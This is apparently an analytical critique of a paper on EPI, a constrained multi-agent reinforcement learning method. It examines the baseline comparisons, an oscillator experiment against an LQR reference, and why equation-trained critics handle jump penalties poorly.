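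The length of training may also have favoured EPI. Training on the MuJoCo tasks lasted 3 million steps (30,000 episodes of 100 steps). In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward on one task rose from 439 after 1 million steps to 1,580 after 10 million, and MACPO's rose from 268 to 798. The environments are not identical, but these results suggest the baselines may have needed several times as much training. EPI also learns a model of the dynamics, which often helps when data is limited.

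### A penalty inside the task cost of an oscillator

The experiment without the epigraph form uses two masses, each on its own spring. At positions x₁ and x₂, with applied forces u₁ and u₂, the task cost is

ℓ = x₁² + x₂² + 2(x₁ − x₂)² + 0.01(u₁² + u₂²).

The goal is therefore to return the masses to zero and keep them close together without using much force. The constraint is that the first mass may be at most 0.02 ahead of the second. For such a small system, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control-theory formula for linear systems with quadratic costs, gives a nearly exact reference solution.

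Wang and colleagues ran EPI once and, at the states it visited, compared its predictions and actions with those of the reference solution and those of a version that replaces the epigraph form with a collision penalty added to ℓ. EPI matched the reference closely. The penalty version's actions were unstable, and its critic's predictions were so far off that the plot divides them by 20 to fit them on the same axis. According to the paper, this happens because a hard penalty makes the correct prediction jump between neighbouring states, and neural networks approximate jumps badly.

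The size of the penalty could account for part of the error. In this environment the task reward is −ℓ/30, while the penalty for a violation is 10. With the masses at 1 and 0 and no force applied, the task cost is 0.1, one hundredth of the penalty. If the policy violates the constraint once, an accurate critic would predict a cost roughly 10 higher than that of a reference solution with no violations. Comparing the critic's predictions with the actual costs of its own policy, including penalties, would show how much of the difference is error.

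The reference solution also has a problem that makes the comparison less exact than it looks. LQR ignores the constraint and can violate it with these settings. If the masses start at rest with the first mass half a unit behind the second, the first overshoots under the standard formula and gets about 0.024 units ahead. The appendix therefore corrects the forces using a barrier condition on the positions. But forces change speeds first and positions only afterwards, so the printed condition does not contain the forces, and the formula for the correction divides by zero. A working version would need a condition on the accelerations. The code may well do something different, and the error is harmless wherever LQR satisfies the constraint without correction.

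### Why a jump defeats an equation-based critic

An ordinary critic learns from totals. If an episode costs 12 from a certain state onwards, training moves the prediction for that state towards 12. In EPI, part of the training instead relies on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, which describes how the correct prediction changes along the agent's path. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it in the form

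−ρV + ∇V·f + r = 0,

where V is the predicted future reward, r is the current reward, ρ is the discount rate and f is the direction and speed in which the state is moving. The term ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes along the path. Without discounting, the equation requires predicted future reward to fall at exactly the rate at which the agent collects it. Training penalises any deviation of the left side from zero at sampled states. A network trained to satisfy an equation like this is called a physics-informed neural network (PINN).

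Suppose an agent drifts to the right at speed 1 and incurs a single cost of 10 when it crosses the line x = 0. The correct prediction of future cost is 10 to the left of the line and 0 to the right. Its slope is zero on both sides, so the cost appears only in the jump at the line. A prediction of 0 everywhere also has zero slope and is correct to the right of the line. It satisfies the equation at every sampled point unless one lands exactly on the line, even though it is wrong by 10 everywhere to the left.

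Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2023) use a very similar example in *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints*. They found that supplying the correct values at just two points, one on each side of the jump, greatly improved the prediction. An ordinary critic gets many such points because every recorded episode supplies totals for the states it visits.

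Spreading the cost over a narrow strip only partly solves the problem. If the strip is 0.001 wide, the agent incurs cost at a rate of 10,000 while crossing it. If each batch has 100 points drawn uniformly from a stretch 2 units long, only about one batch in twenty includes a point in the strip, so most batches show no sign of the cost and the few that do produce a very large error.

EPI also trains the slope of the prediction, using a target that includes the slope of the reward. The 2025 method that introduced this technique assumes that the reward never changes faster than some fixed rate. A penalty that jumps from 0 to 10 violates this assumption. A learned reward model will smooth the jump, but the slope is still 100 if the jump is spread over a width of 0.1, and 1,000 if it is spread over 0.01. The training target therefore depends on how sharply the model reproduces the jump.

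The epigraph form does not add the penalty to the task cost, so V_ret can stay smooth. V_cons is smooth only if the constraint function is smooth, as the distance between two discs is. In the MuJoCo tasks, the listed safety cost is 0 or 1, and if EPI uses it directly, the worst future value also jumps. EPI still did well on these tasks, which suggests that either training used a smoother signal or its critics can handle a jump of 1.

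An ordinary PPO critic also blurs a jump and needs examples of collisions before it can predict them. But PPO's policy update doesn't use the slope of the critic's predictions, only recorded rewards and differences between predictions. EPI's policy update uses ∇V·f, so an error in the slope affects the policy directly. The failure on the oscillator is therefore weak evidence about whether a collision penalty would harm ordinary PPO. In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian learned from 0-or-1 costs with ordinary critics and kept its average cost close to the limit.

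The difference between critics also affects the main comparison, because Wang and colleagues gave the baselines' critics the same equation loss. The penalty of 10 put jumps into the baselines' reward critics if they trained on ψ, but only their cost critics would have this difficulty if they trained on ℓ. Either way, the results are for modified versions of the published MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. The researchers also tested MAPPO-Lagrangian and the barrier method without the equation loss on two particle tasks, and EPI still stayed closer to the targets with less variation. This test left out MACPO and SAC-Lagrangian, and the text describing it gives no violation rates.

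Removing the equation loss from EPI's critic changed the score only slightly, but removing either the slope training or the target loss lowered it a lot. The target loss ties predictions to observed costs, much as an ordinary critic does. The paper mentions only the equation loss when it describes how the baselines were adapted. If the baselines did not also get the slope training, some of EPI's lead may come from a better critic rather than from how it handles safety.

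Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues tested three remedies for the jump in simulated encounters between two vehicles or two drones: adding solved examples to the equation loss, making the penalty gradually steeper during training, and using the epigraph form. The solved examples gave the safest behaviour. The gradually steeper penalty failed to converge on the larger problems when computing time was limited. They also found that a critic with small errors does not necessarily produce a safe controller, so EPI's close match to the reference values on the oscillator is weaker evidence of safety than a count of violations would be.
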